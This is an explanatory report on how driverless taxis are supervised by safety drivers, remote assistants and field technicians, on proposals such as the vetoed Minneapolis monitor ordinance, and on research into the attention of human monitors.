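# Human monitoring of driverless taxis: safety drivers, remote supervision and probationary periods

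## How driverless taxis operate and which people support them

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Riders summon one with a phone app, and it takes them anywhere within a fixed service area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. In February 2026 it sold rides in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix and San Francisco. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla run smaller services, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in Chinese cities.

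Driverless taxis still rely on human staff. Some answer questions from the software, some deal with the police after a collision, and some retrieve cars that have stopped. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey into seven American developers of automated vehicles, reports that all seven rely on remote workers to get vehicles through difficult situations. Lawmakers, unions, cities and researchers have proposed rules that would add to this staff. Some would require a licensed person in the driver's seat, and others would require a fixed number of remote workers per car. These requirements could be permanent or last for a probationary period, during which a fleet must run under extra supervision or limits. Whether such a rule would help depends on what the car already does alone and when a person intervenes.

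### What the car does on its own

A robotaxi's automated driving system replaces the driver. It consists of the sensors, computers and software that do all the driving within set limits, without a person watching the road. Some developers combine cameras with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), while others use cameras alone. Developers also differ in whether they give the car a detailed digital map or only a basic one.

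The law professors Smith and Wansley point out in *Regulating Robotaxis* that every car in a company's fleet runs nearly the same version of this system, so in a sense the whole fleet has one driver. This matters for supervision because a software flaw affects every car that runs it, while a human driver's bad habit affects only one taxi. Many cars may therefore need help on the same evening for the same reason.

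No automated driving system works everywhere. Each has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which its developer intends it to work. In the United States, most of these domains cover marked-off zones in a few warm-weather cities, but robotaxis also operate in Beijing, where it snows. Some roads inside a zone may be off limits.

A developer can keep its cars out of a neighborhood by drawing a line on a map, but keeping them out of a flood is harder because the car has to detect the flood. Smith and Wansley list a robotaxi that fell into a construction pit in China, robotaxis that got stuck on a flooded road in Phoenix, and one that made an illegal U-turn at a police sobriety checkpoint. The checkpoint case is the hardest to design supervision for, because a car making an illegal turn presumably detects no problem and so wouldn't request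 help, whereas a car stuck in water will eventually detect that something is wrong.

### When the car meets something it cannot handle

Markey's office also released the companies' letters, including those from Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and Zoox. The letters are among the fullest public accounts of what happens when an automated vehicle gets into difficulty, but the companies were describing themselves to a senator who was investigating them.

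Waymo's system sends a question to a remote worker even in some situations where it could proceed with confidence, and it keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the software resolves the vast majority of these requests before anyone answers.

If the software still cannot resolve the situation, the car needs an answer from remote staff. By then it will usually have slowed or stopped. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that its remote staff typically deal with cars that are stationary or moving very slowly.

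If a car's request for help goes unanswered, the response doesn't solve the problem, or something on the car has broken, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that it adopts when it cannot continue safely. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this condition from the minimal risk maneuver, the driving that gets the car there. For example, an Aurora truck pulls off the freeway when its request goes unanswered, and Zoox describes an automated pullover.

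Wolf and colleagues assume that the car always completes this maneuver safely, which is a reasonable simplification for a diagram, but the maneuver can fail on real streets. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, mistook the collision for a side impact, and kept driving to the edge of the road, dragging the person underneath it about 20 feet. A car that stops without harming anyone can still block a lane that a fire engine needs. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises a related objection that companies promising a car will pull over if it loses contact with its remote staff are assuming it can get off the road without their help.

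### One stuck car, from first trouble to removal

Suppose a robotaxi with a passenger aboard turns into a street where a utility crew has dug up the lane and set out cones. The software cannot find a path it rates as safe, so the car stops short of the cones and sends a request to the control center. At Motional, the request includes a description of the situation and the car's proposed plan.

The alarm can come from a person as well as from the car. A Tesla rider can ask for help and talk to an operator over a two-way audio link. Wolf and colleagues also assign this role to a fleet manager, who oversees the whole fleet and may notice odd behavior or inconsistent readings before any car reports a fault.

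Waymo's software then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of request. Tesla's operators watch a queue and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. Once connected, the remote worker sees the scene through the car's cameras. Zoox's staff also see the system's planned actions.

The remote worker may approve the car's plan or suggest another path. Motional gives the example of two lane changes that take the car around a blocked pickup area, so that it does not have to wait for traffic to clear. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors currently detect. In one case that Waymo describes, the car did not immediately follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the remote worker proposed again that it merge. The whole exchange usually lasts seconds.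 If the car drives on, the worker may watch it briefly before disconnecting.

The car in our example cannot get away, because the trench runs the full width of the street and a truck has pulled up behind. It stays in its minimal risk condition, and people with more authority take over. Waymo has an Event Response Team that responds to collisions, speaks with the rider and the police, collects data for regulators and coordinates towing. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the team is part of Waymo's American staff, who work in Arizona and Michigan; Waymo's other agents work in the Philippines. A Tesla operator has more options at this stage. They can reboot the car's systems, unlock the doors, change the destination, move the car a short way forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it.

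If none of that works, someone has to go to the car. In the sequence Wolf and colleagues describe, the remote operator switches off the automated driving system, so that it stops computing a path, and tells the fleet manager. The fleet manager sends a local incident technician (their term is "field operator"), who drives the car by hand until the automation can resume, or takes it off the road. A tow truck may also come. Police officers or firefighters may already have been waiting beside the car for some time to talk to a human, and the passenger may need another ride.

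Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will penalize companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A remote worker answers in seconds, but a technician has to cross a city, possibly through the traffic jam that the stopped car has caused. Where the technicians wait therefore probably matters more for this rule than how fast the control center reacts.

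Wolf and colleagues based their sequence on earlier literature and meetings with engineers and fleet operators, and they say it still needs testing on real roads. The companies' own procedures may differ in order and detail.

### Six arrangements and how to tell them apart

Companies, laws and newspapers use many different names for these jobs. Zoox has "TeleGuidance tacticians," Motional has "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents, and Markey's office calls them all remote assistance operators. It is easier to ignore the titles and ask who notices the problem, who decides what to do about it, and who moves the car.

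| Arrangement | Where the person is | Who notices the problem | Who decides | Who moves the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | The safety driver or the software | The safety driver, who can take over at any time | The safety driver, with wheel and pedals |
| Passenger-seat monitor with a stop control | Front passenger seat | The monitor or the software | The monitor, but only on whether to stop | The software, which brings the car to a halt |
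| Remote monitoring | Control center, watching continuously | The remote monitor or the software | The remote monitor, on whether to step in | The software, unless someone starts remote driving |
| Remote assistance | Control center, waiting for requests | Usually the software, sometimes a passenger | The software, which accepts or rejects a person's advice | The software |
| Remote driving | Control center, with driving controls | The software or a remote monitor | The remote driver | The remote driver |
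| Local incident technician | Nearby, then at the car | Someone else, who sends the technician | The technician, with the control center | The technician, by hand or with a tow truck |

The safety driver is the oldest of these roles. Companies that tested automated cars on public roads in the 2010s kept one behind the wheel, and some began testing without one near the end of that decade. Putting an employee in the passenger seat is an intermediate step, which Tesla used when it opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Both are in-car monitors, people aboard who watch the automated driving and can intervene. A safety driver can steer around a cyclist, but someone with only a stop control can do no more than stop the car. Stopping is usually the right choice but is occasionally very dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing. Afterward, a person or the software still has to move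 the car.

Remote monitoring and remote assistance are the two roles people confuse most often, because both involve someone at a desk looking at camera images. A remote monitor watches whether or not the car has requested help, while a remote assistant waits for a request. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo insists that its agents do not continuously monitor any car or set of cars. Zoox is less clear, saying that its remote staff monitor the fleet but also that they are not "in the loop" until the system sends a request. The distinction matters because remote assistance depends on the software detecting that it has a problem. If a car turns illegally at a checkpoint without detecting one, remote assistance offers little protection, but a remote monitor might notice the error.

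How well a person can monitor a driverless taxi depends partly on how much else they are watching. Wolf and colleagues have each remote operator watch one car at a time and leave the fleet manager to oversee the fleet. They are unsure whether someone overseeing a whole fleet knows enough about any single car to order it to stop.

Remote driving differs from remote assistance in that the remote worker controls the car's motion. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox told Markey that their remote staff cannot drive their cars. Tesla's remote staff can in rare cases, but they may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. According to Smith and Wansley, Baidu uses remote driving as needed on Chinese freeways. German law allows remote assistance but prohibits remote driving.

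The companies argue that remote assistance is safe largely because the software can reject a remote worker's advice. This protection is real but incomplete, because the software can also accept bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

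One person can also move between several of these arrangements in a single incident. A Tesla operator, for example, might begin by giving advice and end by driving the car remotely. A rule that applies only to people employed as "remote drivers", rather than to anyone who drives remotely, would therefore miss people who do so for thirty seconds a month.

### A hard case: telling a stopped car to creep forward

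A driverless taxi might stop partly in the travel lane of a fast road, and a remote worker viewing its camera images might tell it to creep forward onto the shoulder. That instruction could be considered either advice or driving.

Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo describes it in the same answer in which it says it has not used remote driving. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla has a similar command, a short low-speed "nudge" forward or backward, and lists it separately from direct control.

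Because the car has already stopped, asking who notices the problem does not help distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The remote worker decides that the car should move, but the definitions give different answers about the movement itself. Wolf and colleagues define remote driving as performing some or all of the driving in real time by directly controlling speed and steering. A command that fixes both looks much like remote driving. Aurora, summarizing an industry best-practice document on remote assistance, says the automated driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. If the command already fixes the speed and steering angle, the system has little left to determine except whether to go at all.

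The creep command counts as remote assistance, as a very specific piece of advice, if the system keeps checking for a person in front of the car and can override the command by staying still or braking. If the car carries out the command without checking, the remote worker is driving it, even at low speed. Waymo says it designs its cars to reject unsafe path suggestions, but it does not say whether this covers the creep tool.

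In Germany, the same remote operator's button could be legal or illegal depending on whether a software check lets the car refuse the command. No one outside the company can see that check, so a regulator would do better to ask for proof that the car can refuse than to argue about what to call the button.

### How many cars there are, and who still rides along

Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 cars on February 17, 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 by October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and notes that the information about the plan comes from unnamed people familiar with it. Reaching 8,000 would mean doubling the fleet in little more than two months, so some skepticism about the date seems fair.

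In February the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides each week, or roughly 190 miles and 19 rides per car per day. A supervision rule that looks modest for one car therefore applies to a great deal of driving.

Comparable figures for the other services are scarce. Neither Tesla nor Zoox told Markey how many cars it had. Baidu was running 400 robotaxis in Wuhan without staff aboard in August 2024, but that count is too old to compare with Waymo's.

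Waymo's passenger service runs with no employee in the car, although it still employs professional drivers to validate its technology. Tesla began adding cars without a human monitor to its fleet in January 2026, in limited numbers at first. When Markey's office reported in the spring of 2026, Motional still usually had a person supervising in the car. Mainly companies at an earlier stage still use in-car monitors, so a law requiring them would change Waymo's operation far more than Motional's.

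### What a supervision rule has to specify

Anyone writing a rule on supervision has to answer four questions, and a proposal that leaves one open can require almost nothing.

A rule can require the person monitoring a driverless taxi to hold a driver's license, complete training, or have no other duties during the shift. It also has to specify whether that person must watch continuously or may wait for requests.

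A person can monitor a driverless taxi from the driver's seat, the passenger seat or a control center. Each position gives them a different view of the road and different ways to respond to what they see. For remote staff, the country they work in also matters.

The number of cars each remote worker supports is usually expressed as a staffing ratio, the number of remote staff on duty to the number of cars. Waymo's figures for February 2026 were about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 1:43. Those agents answer requests, whereas a rule on continuous monitoring with the same ratio would require one person to watch 43 cars at once.

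A requirement for human monitoring can be permanent, or it can lapse after a set time, mileage or safety record, much as California's permits already let a company start with a safety driver and later apply to run without one. If the requirement can lapse, the rule has to specify what evidence ends it and who judges that evidence.

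## Proposals to require a person in the car

In October 2026, Minneapolis came within two votes of requiring a person in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Boston councilors and Minnesota legislators have proposed similar requirements. New York City and Washington, D.C., already require a safety driver, but their rules apply to testing. Supporters of these measures cite safety and jobs, often together, but each argument needs its own evidence.

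### The Minneapolis ordinance

*Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Waymo began testing in Minneapolis and St. Paul in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a driver in front. Council member Robin Wonsley complained in her newsletter, *Ward 2 Updates* (2025), that the company had told the mayor's office the week before but nobody had told the council or the public. The episode reminded her of Uber and Lyft's arrival a decade earlier, after which the city spent years catching up on rules.

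Wonsley and three colleagues then proposed an ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis. Companies would need a city license to run robotaxis, and every car would have to carry a "human safety monitor" while operating. The monitor would need immediate access to "steering, braking, and acceleration," according to the text quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). In practice, that means sitting in the driver's seat. Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors* adds that the monitor would need a Minnesota driver's license and that the company would have to pay at least the minimum wage. The reported terms don't cover the monitor's training or how closely they must watch the road.

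The ordinance would have taken effect on October 1, 2027. Wonsley said the delay would give the city time to amend the rules before robotaxis began operating. But Waymo had not announced when it would open in Minneapolis, and the reported terms would not have stopped it from carrying passengers with an empty driver's seat before that date. The requirement could therefore have missed the company's first months in the city, when it would know least about the streets.

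The Minneapolis City Council passed the driverless vehicle ordinance 7–6 on October 1, 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the council voted 7–5 in favor of an override on October 15, short of the nine votes needed.

FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council votes on MPD overtime, driverless cars, mayor subpoena power* concludes that driverless cars can now proceed in the city with nobody behind the wheel. No city rule prevents this, but the state's position is less clear. Minnesota's transportation department says state law neither prohibits nor specifically authorizes testing automated vehicles, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports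 that it is also unclear whether cities have the legal authority to regulate the cars.

Wonsley plans to try again with other robotaxi rules but has not said what they are. Her side still appears to be two votes short of overriding a veto. In November the council failed to override Frey's vetoes on a police chief's nomination and on data centers, with a 7–5 vote each time, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*. A new ordinance therefore probably needs terms that Frey will sign. His veto letter lists the subjects he thinks the city should address, including curb space, emergency response, traffic enforcement, insurance and data reporting.

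On October 14, St. Paul's council voted 7–0 to have the planning commission study driverless cars and recommend rules before any company starts commercial service, according to Mass Transit's *St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo*.

### Minnesota's bills and the limits of city power

State legislators had proposed a broader requirement in the spring of 2026. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H.F. No. 4216* (2026) defines a "human safety operator" as a properly licensed person seated in the driver's seat. According to the Minnesota Senate's *SF 4381 Summary*, the Senate version would make every commercial permit require such an operator in any automated vehicle carrying passengers or goods. An advisory board would evaluate each application, but the state's transportation commissioner could ignore its recommendation. Burress's *Bill Summary H.F. 4216* (2026) gives the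 effective date as the day after enactment, without the delay that Minneapolis later allowed.

A rival bill in the Minnesota House would have barred cities from adding their own requirements for automated vehicles. State senator Scott Dibble told Axios that blocking local control was a "non-starter." The session ended without a law of either kind.

Mayor Frey's office warned that the Minneapolis ordinance was "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us." Even if the council had overridden the mayor, the state could have removed the requirement at its next legislative session. Colorado has already pre-empted its cities. Denver officials told a council committee that a 2017 state law prevents them from requiring a permit or demanding data from Waymo (Denver7, *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*), so the city probably could not require a monitor either. An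 Illinois bill would similarly stop Chicago from regulating the vehicles (Steinke, 2026, *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*).

### Boston, New York and Washington

Boston's proposal dates from the fall of 2025. Bloomberg News' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) describes an ordinance that would begin with a study of how robotaxis affect the employment of rideshare drivers. No self-driving car could operate in the city until the study was finished and the city had set its permit requirements. After that, each car would still need a human safety operator inside who could intervene. The reported wording doesn't specify the driver's seat, so it might allow a monitor on the passenger side.

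The council was due to discuss the Boston proposal at the end of October 2025, and councilors expected further hearings and possibly large changes. The proposal had apparently not become law a year later, since FOX 9 reported in October 2026 that Minneapolis would have been the first American city with such a requirement. It is unclear whether the Boston sponsors are still pursuing it. Rogelberg writes that no other city had proposed a similar measure, which overlooks Boston.

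New York City's requirement is older and applies to testing. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Autonomous (Self-Driving) Vehicles* (2021) took effect on September 7, 2021, and requires companies to certify that a test vehicle will operate more safely than a human driver would. The department (2021) explained that it would judge the technology, the operator and the safety procedures together. This is a sensible way to judge a car with a monitor aboard, because a mediocre system with an alert operator might pass where a good system with a dozing operator might fail.

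The city later added a permit system that requires a safety driver behind the wheel at all times. AutoTechInsight's *New York City introduces permitting system for autonomous vehicle testing* reports that the system excludes companies with no testing experience in other cities. Applicants must report earlier crashes and how often their safety drivers had to take control. City officials hoped to avoid what had happened in San Francisco, where driverless cars blocked roads and obstructed buses and emergency vehicles. New York's rules also required safety drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

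Steinke, writing in late October 2026, says New York City still requires a human operator for testing. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing automated vehicles to expand beyond the city, but Rogelberg reports that she withdrew the plan in February 2026. That leaves companies without an obvious route to driverless passenger service in the state.

Washington, D.C., may stop requiring safety drivers. Current law allows testing only with a person behind the wheel, and Waymo said in July 2026 that it had driven more than 300,000 miles there, a distance its national fleet was covering in about half a day. In November, councilmember Charles Allen released a revised bill that would allow driverless testing and then limited passenger service by 2028. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) reports that the bill would also cap the number of automated vehicles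 at 800 across all companies. It was then awaiting a committee vote.

### When the person may leave

These measures differ most in whether a company can ever earn the right to remove the person.

| Measure | What it covers | Where the person sits | Condition for removing the person | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis ordinance | Robotaxi service | Driver's seat | None reported | Vetoed; override failed |
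| Boston proposal | Robotaxi service | Inside the car | None reported | Apparently not adopted |
| Minnesota bills | Commercial passenger and goods transport | Driver's seat | None in the summary of the requirement | Not enacted |
| New York City permits | Testing | Driver's seat | None reported | Still described as in force in October |
| Washington, D.C., law | Testing | Driver's seat | None now; Allen's bill would add a driverless phase | In force; bill in committee |
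| California permits | Testing, then service | Driver's seat at first | Company obtains a driverless permit | In force |

California is the only place in the table where a company can already move past the requirement for a person in the car, by advancing from one permit to the next. Boston's employment study determines when the cars may enter the city, but they must still carry an operator after that, so the study does not serve as a probationary period. The New York and Washington requirements are temporary only in that testing is supposed to lead to something else, and New York has no further permit for a company that completes its tests.

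Wonsley called her ordinance "a starting point," and a later council could have repealed the requirement. That possibility is weaker than an exit condition because a company can't plan around it the way it can work toward a mileage target or a crash rate.

BikeMN, a Minnesota group, has argued for a middle position. Its *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Policy Position* supports a phased introduction with real oversight and says automated systems should be the best drivers on the road, better than the average human. A legislator could make that standard the condition for ending a requirement to have a person in the car, but would first have to choose a numerical threshold and decide who checks that it has been met.

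### The safety case, premise by premise

The safety argument for requiring a person in the car depends on three claims: that robotaxis still fail in rare cases, that a person aboard would catch those failures, and that no cheaper safeguard would do the same job.

Several incidents support the first claim. A Waymo car drove into a Denver farmers market because it treated a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, and Waymo cars in the city have also driven into active paving work, including wet asphalt. During a 2025 power outage in San Francisco, Waymo cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company temporarily suspended service. Drivers' unions argue more generally that automated cars cannot handle severe weather, road hazards or disrupted traffic.

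Opponents reply that human drivers fail more often. Steinke cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. The study found that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in comparable places. At a Minneapolis hearing, resident Jeff Stromberg told council members that they were ignoring such data.

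The study is a serious objection to the claim that robotaxis are more dangerous than ordinary taxis, but a weaker objection to requiring a monitor. It compares driverless cars with human drivers, whereas the case for a monitor depends on comparing driverless cars with the same cars plus a person. A robotaxi could be much safer than the average driver and safer still with someone ready to brake. Steinke also points out, with Chicago's winters in mind, that the findings came from places such as Phoenix, and the same concern applies to Minneapolis.

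Steinke also argues that pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, have not consented to being around robotaxis. She accepts that asking everyone on a street for permission is impractical, and concludes that this makes independent oversight and public input more important. Her argument is a good reason to give the public a say in the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules should require a monitor.

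The second claim, that a person aboard would catch the failures, depends partly on how quickly a failure develops. Someone in the driver's seat would probably notice market stalls or a paving crew ahead in time to brake. A sudden swerve would leave almost no time to react, so they would have to be watching already. David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, explained the robotaxis' good record by noting that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention." A human monitor has less to do than a driver, so their attention may wander more. Experiments on monitoring have measured this problem.

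Supporters can reply that even an inattentive monitor is useful once the car has stopped. If a robotaxi is stuck in front of a fire engine, the person in the driver's seat can take the wheel and move it, while a technician would first have to travel to the car. The second claim is therefore strongest for blocked streets and weakest for sudden collisions, where a successful intervention would matter most.

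The third claim is the hardest to defend, because cities and states have many other options. They can limit the number of cars, as Allen's bill would, or keep them out of difficult areas and bad weather. They can fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews, as California plans to, or require remote monitoring and technicians stationed nearby. Requiring someone in the car would take at least one person per car, while Waymo has one remote agent for about every 43 cars. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer objected that the Minneapolis sponsors had refused even to wait for a full research report, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*.

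The best reply is that a city can verify that a person is in the car. A police officer can look through the window and see whether someone is in the driver's seat, but can't see whether a remote worker in another state is paying attention or whether the software has improved since last month. For a city that can't demand data, a monitor in the car may be the only safeguard it can check for itself. A person in the car also doesn't depend on a mobile network.

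That reply supports requiring a monitor while the city knows little about the fleet. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent monitor, because the city could learn about the fleet from crash reports and records of takeovers at far lower cost.

### The jobs argument

The jobs argument would apply even if robotaxis never crashed. Wonsley says nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers work in Minneapolis and that robotaxis could threaten their livelihoods. CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles* reports that Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, expects fewer trips and longer waits between them. Many of the city's rideshare drivers are immigrants, and CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares* quotes council vice president Jamal Osman urging Frey, "Don't veto immigrant jobs."

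Driverless taxis would probably take few rides from Minneapolis rideshare drivers at first. Waymo has 60 cars in Denver, where it opened in September 2026. At its national average of about 19 rides per car per day, a fleet of that size in Minneapolis would give about 1,140 rides a day. Even if all those rides were taken from rideshare drivers, the loss would be about one ride a day for every nine drivers. Goldman Sachs projects that robotaxis will have about 8 percent of the American rideshare market by 2030, up from less than 1 percent in 2025. But fleets can grow quickly, and robotaxis could take far more than the national share in a single city, so drivers have reason to worry about later years.

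Frey answers that technology has always moved work from one industry to another. "We used to have elevator operators," he told FOX 9. He also recalled writing the ordinance that legalized rideshare in Minneapolis, despite protests that it was too much change at once. History may well support his view of the industry as a whole, but that doesn't help a driver who has a car loan and no other work to go to. Maurice Washington, who has driven for rideshare companies for 12 years, asked the council not to let 10,000 drivers "sit by the wayside."

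A stronger objection is that a monitor requirement may do little for the drivers it is meant to protect. If Waymo complied, it could choose whom to hire as monitors and pay them the minimum wage, and rideshare drivers who lost trips would have no claim to those jobs. If Waymo stayed away, the drivers would keep their customers. The ordinance would therefore protect existing drivers best by keeping robotaxis out, which its sponsors deny is its purpose.

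Wonsley replies that the rule keeps rideshare companies and robotaxi companies "on a level playing field," because both would have to pay someone to sit in each car. This would remove much of the robotaxi's price advantage and slow the loss of trips. Passengers would also pay for the protection through higher fares, and would keep paying indefinitely unless the council set an end date.

Two other proposals deal more directly with people who already drive for a living, though neither guarantees anyone an income. Allen's bill in Washington would give rideshare drivers and workers at the robotaxi companies' maintenance facilities the right to organize. St. Paul's study is to cover job losses and how displaced workers might move into other work.

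A rule designed for safety would require trained, alert monitors from the fleet's first day until there was enough evidence to remove them. If the aim were to protect jobs, the rule would keep a paid person in every car for as long as possible, whether or not that person paid attention. The reported Minneapolis terms include a wage floor but no training standard and no provision for ending the requirement. Apart from the demand for immediate access to the controls, the terms fit the jobs argument better, as does the ordinance's name.

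### Is the requirement a ban?

Waymo called the Minneapolis ordinance "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles" and noted that none of the 15 cities where it operates has a similar law. Frey agreed, saying, "It doesn't make sense to require a driver in a driverless car." Wonsley says her ordinance is not a ban. In Boston, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher had earlier accused the council of considering a ban "based entirely on vibes."

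Taken literally, her statement is correct. Waymo, Motional and Tesla have all run automated cars with staff aboard, so they know how to do it. But in a car built without a steering wheel or pedals, like Zoox's, nobody aboard could have the access to the controls that the ordinance requires.

Waymo has the stronger argument on commercial grounds. The main financial advantage of a robotaxi is that nobody has to be paid to sit in it. A company that must permanently employ a monitor for every car pays for both an automated car and the equivalent of a taxi driver. It could legally operate in Minneapolis but would have little reason to choose the city over one of its other markets. The absence of such laws in Waymo's 15 cities, however, shows only that the rule would be unusual.

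Passengers would also lose the option of riding alone, which matters especially to some disabled people. In his veto letter, Frey cited testimony that rideshare drivers had canceled trips because of a service animal or a wheelchair. Waymo lists the Minnesota chapters of the National Federation of the Blind, the Blinded Veterans Association and the Epilepsy Foundation among its supporters. BikeMN, which has doubts about automated cars, also reports that disability advocates told the legislature the technology could help them avoid discrimination by human drivers.

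A monitor would bring back only some of the problems these riders describe. Rideshare drivers can cancel a trip when they see a guide dog, but the city could write the rule so that monitors have no say over which trips the car accepts. Any version of the requirement would still put a stranger in the car, which is a problem for passengers who want to ride alone. Frey's letter also cites riders' fear of sexual assault.

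Disability access is another reason for cities to regulate robotaxis. Denver council members raised concerns about wheelchair access after an official told them that no state law requires accessible vehicles. Allen's bill includes accessibility requirements. A monitor could help a passenger fold a wheelchair or find the door, but the reported Minneapolis terms assign no such duty, and coverage of the dispute names no disability group that asked for one.

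The argument that requiring a person in the car amounts to a ban is much weaker if the requirement is temporary. Waymo has already paid people to sit in its cars in Minneapolis for about a year without earning any fares there. If it next carried paying passengers with a monitor aboard, it would earn some revenue. It could treat the monitors' wages as a cost of entering the city, provided it knew what it had to achieve before it could remove the monitors.

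## How well an in-car monitor catches errors

The case for putting a person in a robotaxi depends on that person catching the software's errors. This is hard because a monitor may have two or three seconds to prevent a collision, after hours in which the car has needed no help. People are bad at this kind of watching, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves.

### Four steps in a few seconds

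To stop a robotaxi from hitting someone, a monitor has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake, judge that it will not correct itself, and act. Then the car has to respond.

When a pedestrian steps off the curb, an ordinary driver brakes, but a monitor first has to guess whether the software has detected the pedestrian. The monitor can't tell from the car's motion whether it will brake until the moment it should start slowing, so judging takes time that an ordinary driver doesn't need. Braking at every doubt would be safer for the pedestrian, but the car would then do little of its own driving. Uber expected the operators of its test cars to intervene only when a collision was imminent, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board.

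Taking over can also lead to a crash. The report mentions an earlier incident in which an Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, steered away and hit a parked car.

At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 meters every second. If the monitor takes 1.5 seconds to notice, judge and act, the car travels about 20 meters before braking starts. It then needs about 10 more meters to stop if it brakes at 0.92 g (nearly the acceleration due to gravity), which police found Uber's test car could reach on a dry road. The table shows what happens to a person standing 35 meters ahead if the monitor takes longer to react.

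| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result for a person 35 meters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 20.1 m | 30.1 m | Car stops about 5 meters short |
| 2.0 seconds | 26.8 m | 36.8 m | Car hits them at about 13 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 33.5 m | 43.5 m | Car hits them at about 28 mph |
| 3.0 seconds | 40.2 m | 50.2 m | Car hits them at 30 mph, before braking starts |

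One extra second turns a safe stop into a collision at almost full speed, because the car loses all its speed in the last 10 meters. Every result in the table would be worse on a wet road.

The 1.5-second figure is also for someone who is already watching, with a foot near the brake. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, suggests in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that a person whom the car calls back to driving in the middle of a dangerous situation needs far longer, perhaps 45 seconds or a minute. His estimate is an opinion rather than a measurement. It concerns someone who was doing something else, but that also describes a monitor whose mind has wandered, even if their eyes are on the road.

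### Why attention fades

People watching for a rare event get worse at spotting it over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on tasks such as air traffic control, military surveillance, factory inspection and long-distance driving. Performance fell within the first fifteen minutes, and sometimes within five.

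Researchers disagree about why monitors' attention fades. Some think the task is too dull. Others think sustained watching is hard mental work that wears people out, and a review of behavioral and brain measurements that Calvert and colleagues cite favors this view. Giving the monitor more to do could relieve boredom, but if the problem is strain, extra duties might make the watching worse, and the monitor needs rest.

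Automation complacency, another weakness, is the poor monitoring that follows when someone trusts a machine more than they should. It depends more on how reliable the machine has been than on how long the person has been watching. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Investigators and experimenters have found complacency in airliner crashes, air traffic control, simulated factory monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. Warnings from the machine help only if their number is about right, because frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the machine and very rare ones encourage them to trust it too much.

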